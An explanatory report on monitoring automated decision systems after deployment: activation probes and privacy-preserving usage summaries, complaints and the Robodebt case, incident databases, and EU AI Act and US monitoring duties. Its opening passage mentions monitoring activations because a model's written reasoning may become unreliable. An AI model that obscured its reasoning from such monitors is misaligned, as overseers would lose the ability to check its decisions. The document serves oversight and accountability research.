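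A probe doesn't depend on the model describing its reasoning accurately, so it is attractive if written reasoning becomes less reliable. OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring for that reason, according to Financial Express, though the report gives no accuracy figures. If all the age-related examples used to train a probe came from sales jobs, it might learn to recognise sales jobs instead of age. A probe also needs retraining when the model changes. An employer that rents a model normally can't see its activations, so it would have to rely on the supplier or run a model whose internal values are public.

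### Summaries of usage

A supplier with thousands of customers may want to know what they use its model for without having staff read their conversations. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this purpose. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title for each group. Clio removes groups that come from too few people, so analysts see only general descriptions and how common each use is.

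Such a tool could reveal that many customers use a general writing assistant to rank job applicants, a use the supplier may never have tested. It could also show that recruiters often ask the model to rewrite its reasons for a rejection. A classifier would find these uses only if someone had thought to look for them.

The summaries can't establish whether a particular rejection was fair, because the tool leaves out the details needed to judge it. They are also poorly suited to finding rare harms. If only three recruiters ask the model to screen out applicants who might become pregnant, the rule that protects small groups may remove those requests from the results. The language model that writes the summaries can also make mistakes, so a supplier should test it on artificial conversations with known topics.

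## What do complaints, incident reports and legal duties add?

A rejected applicant often knows things about her case that the operator never recorded, such as what she earns, whether the debt on her file belongs to somebody with the same name, and what happened to her after the refusal. The operator can learn this from complaints and appeals, which are the only way to discover some faults.

### What one complaint can reveal

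The woman whose income reached the bank as zero could expose the fault with a payslip. Staff who trace a single complaint to its decision record can find the wrong value the same day, then search for everyone else whose income dropped to zero that month. A statistical monitor needs enough bad cases to stand out from normal variation.

Complaints also reveal cases the designers didn't foresee. Suppose a nurse works part-time at two hospitals, but the application form has room for only one employer, so the scorecard receives half her income. The checks on inputs would miss the error because the value is plausible and nothing has drifted.

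Harm after the decision is also easy to overlook. If a benefits agency wrongly stops a payment and restores it six weeks later, its records show a corrected case, though the claimant may have lost her flat in the meantime.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators and developers may be unable to detect some harms, especially diffuse ones, unless the people affected report them. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered technical services, so the share could be quite different for systems that decide on loans or benefits.

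### Robodebt

In Australia, complaints revealed a fault in a welfare system almost three years before the government admitted it. From 2016, the welfare agency used software to look for past overpayments, a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't supply old payslips, the software spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

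Suppose a man received benefits for the first half of a year, when he had no income, then found a job that paid A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. He reported everything correctly, and his tax record showed A$26,000. The software would have spread that income evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and wrongly calculated that he owed money for the time he was unemployed.

By January 2017, people were describing such debts in newspapers and in complaints to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The ombudsman's report that April recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients, but not an end to the averaging. A month earlier, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, had ruled that averaged income alone didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor stopped averaging. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so most other recipients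 never heard of the ruling. The government conceded only in November 2019, in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case. In 2020 it promised to refund 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million.

A drift monitor would probably have found nothing wrong, because the annual incomes were generally accurate and the software divided them by 26 in the same way every month. Repayments would have been a misleading sign that the debts were correct, because some people paid debts they didn't owe when they couldn't find payslips from years earlier. Staff could have found the fault by checking a random sample of debts against payslips, but people had already described it in their complaints.

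### Why the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm

To complain, people have to know about the decision, suspect that it is wrong, know how to contest it, and have the time and documents to do so. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims. Half of these claimants suspect a mistake, 40% of those know how to appeal, and a quarter of those do appeal, so the agency receives 50 appeals. If it then prints clear instructions on its letters and the share who know how to appeal rises from 40% to 80%, appeals double to 100 even though the agency makes no more mistakes.

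Comparing groups by their complaints is just as risky. People who speak the official language badly, or who fear trouble with the authorities, may complain least even if the system harms them most. Someone who was never shown a housing advertisement doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Hardly anyone complains about a mistake in their own favour, so complaints reveal few of the claims that an agency wrongly paid.

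The share of appeals that succeed doesn't measure the error rate. If 200 of 10,000 refused claimants appeal and 80 win, the success rate is 40%, but those 200 people probably had better cases than the rest. If the appeals were decided correctly, they show only that at least 80 refusals, or 0.8%, were wrong. To estimate how many refusals were wrong in total, the agency would have to recheck a random sample of them.

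Complaints are more useful as leads than as statistics. An operator can record the reason for each complaint, link it to the decision record, and look for complaints that describe the same problem. If five people all mention a second employer, the operator should investigate, even if the total number of complaints is falling.

### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of harm from many systems so that others can learn from them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor takes its cases from the news media. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository also accept reports from the public.

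News coverage strongly influences what these databases contain. A chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to be reported than a scorecard that wrongly refuses 300 people, because each of those people is told in a private letter. If the number of entries doubles, systems may be doing more harm, but there may also be more systems in use or more journalists writing about them. The databases can't be used to calculate an error rate because they don't record how many decisions each system made.

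Totals from different databases aren't comparable either. The AIID includes alleged near misses, whereas the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a failure that affects many people, such as Robodebt, which could be one incident or 470,000.

These databases are good for finding out what can go wrong. An agency planning to automate debt collection could read about earlier failures and test for them. However, many operators don't share what they learn. Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information among the problems that affect all kinds of monitoring.

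### Did the operators behind known incidents monitor their systems?

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used the AIID to look for signs of monitoring in cases where AI systems had caused harm. They began with 1,365 records, removed scams, copyright disputes and other cases that didn't fit, and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026. They used automated text analysis to search the reports and the database's fields for evidence of compliance with the EU's AI Act and data protection law, and with a voluntary NIST framework.

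In 77.1% of incidents, they found no evidence of the post-market monitoring (monitoring after a product goes on sale or into use) that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. The results differed sharply depending on who discovered the problem. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who found the incident | Incidents | At least partly compliant with Article 72 |
|---|---|---|
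| The organisation's own monitoring | 24 | 21 (87.5%) |
| Journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders | 456 | 24 (5.3%) |

Mumtaz and colleagues call internal monitoring a strong indicator of compliance and a plausible cause of it. But part of this gap comes from how they coded the incidents. They judged compliance with Article 72 from words about monitoring in the reports and from how the incident came to light, so any incident found by internal monitoring already came with evidence of monitoring.

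Internal detection can't have automatically made an incident count as compliant, since three of the 24 internally detected incidents didn't. But the paper doesn't report how large the gap would be if the coding ignored the detection method. The significance test (p < 0.001) doesn't show this either, because a link created by the coding would also be significant. The paper's caveats cover the small sample and the selection of incidents, but not the overlap between detection method and compliance coding.

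The paper also reports a smaller gap under the NIST framework, 95.8% against 58.1%. It describes the two frameworks as independent, which seems doubtful because the same evidence may have counted under both. Continuous monitoring, as NIST defines it, was coded in 9.4% of incidents, the same share as the 45 of 480 incidents in the last column of the table.

The 77.1% figure mostly reflects what reports leave out. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest, for example, has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring plan. The figure also doesn't mean that 77.1% of the organisations broke the law, because the duty covers only certain systems on the EU market and in practice had not started to apply to them. Mumtaz and colleagues say that their coding is no substitute for a legal judgment.

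Outsiders found 95% of the incidents in the database, but their share of all faults could be lower. Suppose operators find 1,000 faults and outsiders find another 1,000. If 1% of the first group and 19% of the second end up in the database, it will contain 10 internal discoveries and 190 external ones. Outsiders would then account for 95% of the entries despite finding only half the faults. The paper acknowledges this kind of selection but still uses the 24 internal cases to suggest that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85%, a projection the data can't support.

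### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act calls the developer that supplies a system the provider, and the operator the deployer. An organisation that builds its own system is both. Most of the monitoring duties concern high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs and credit scoring as examples. The duties are divided as follows:

| | Developer | Operator |
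|---|---|---|
| Automatic records (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Build the system so that it logs events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitoring (Articles 26 and 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, following a written plan | Monitor the system according to the developer's instructions, pass on relevant information, and suspend use if there is reason to think it poses a risk |
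| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Report to the national authority | Inform the developer immediately, then the authority |

Six months is too short for comparing loans with defaults, but other rules may require banks to keep records for longer.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act makes the developer responsible for checking whether the system still meets the legal requirements, using data that operators "may" provide. But in lending, for example, it is the operator who knows which borrowers defaulted. The developer may also lack evidence from its own suppliers, as with the recruitment systems that Punzi and colleagues describe.

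According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, developers must report a serious incident within 15 days of when they, or where applicable the operator, become aware of it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so systematic discrimination in lending might qualify. Near misses and most ordinary mistakes wouldn't. Because the time limit starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, a company that monitors its system badly may have fewer incidents to report.

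The Act also makes complaints easier. Operators that use a high-risk system of this kind to make or prepare decisions about people must tell them so. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them, and Article 85 lets them complain to the authority.

#### Dates and guidance

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The postponement covers the part of the Act that defines high-risk systems and contains Articles 12, 19 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in another part, but they concern only high-risk systems, so they will have little effect before those dates. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the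 same two dates for incident reporting.

If a bank starts using a scorecard before December 2027, the duties apply only once the scorecard's design changes significantly. Developers and operators of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. The exemption for private operators is unfortunate for monitoring, because a model that nobody has updated for years is particularly likely to have drifted.

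The guidance isn't complete either. Article 72 originally required the Commission to adopt binding rules with a template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. The Omnibus replaced the binding rules with guidance and a template, due by 2 September 2027. Developers of recruitment and credit systems will then have three months to use them before their duties begin. The Commission has also issued draft guidance on reporting serious incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins reported that companies could comment until 7 November 2025, but Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft in August 2026.

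The Omnibus removes one obstacle to monitoring by allowing operators, as well as developers, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity. They may do so only under strict conditions and when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

The Act might not have covered Robodebt. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, and it isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as Robodebt's rule of dividing an annual income by 26.

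### Federal agencies and New York employers

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but federal agencies must monitor some of the AI systems they use. A memo the White House budget office issued in April 2025, M-25-21, sets requirements for AI systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor their performance and any harmful effects afterwards, and offer a way to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using such systems, although an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

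Little seems to be public about how well agencies carry out this monitoring. In December 2023, before the memo, the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate information in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, which matters because an agency can hardly monitor a system it doesn't know it has.

Since July 2023, employers in New York City may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool will be used. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool selects 20% of men and 15% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it doesn't require auditors to check whether the tool picks good candidates or employers to monitor it between audits.

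Few employers seem to publish these audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The rate of compliance is unknown, because employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and those that don't use such tools have nothing to publish.

The city enforces the law mainly in response to complaints, and it received only two in the two years to June 2025, according to a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller. Applicants may not know that software rejected them, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department. The city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

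### Should operators monitor themselves?

Operators have to do most of the routine monitoring because they have the records, see the outcomes first, and can correct a fault the same day. An outside body doing this for every bank and benefits agency would need a huge staff and constant access to personal data.

Operators may not want to find certain faults. The Australian government had already counted the expected savings from Robodebt in its budget. It had the complaints and the tribunal's rulings, so better statistics alone probably wouldn't have stopped the scheme.

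Independent reviewers have less reason to overlook problems, but they need access to the underlying cases. Guidehouse could check Meta's arithmetic but not its data. The New York figures suggest that effort matters too, since the city and the state's auditors reached very different results even though neither worked for the employers.

Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to give it access to their systems, and appoint independent experts, including after a complaint. These powers cover only some systems, mainly those whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most of the others. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can ask those authorities for the documents the Act requires, which won't necessarily include individual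 decisions.

A sensible arrangement would leave daily monitoring to the operator and give an outside body the right to draw its own random sample of cases. If 2% of an agency's decisions were wrong, a sample of 200 would have a 98% chance of containing at least one wrong decision. The reviewers should be able to contact the people concerned, because a wrong fact in the file can make a bad decision look correct. They should also receive copies of complaints directly, so that an operator can't quietly settle each one without fixing the underlying fault.
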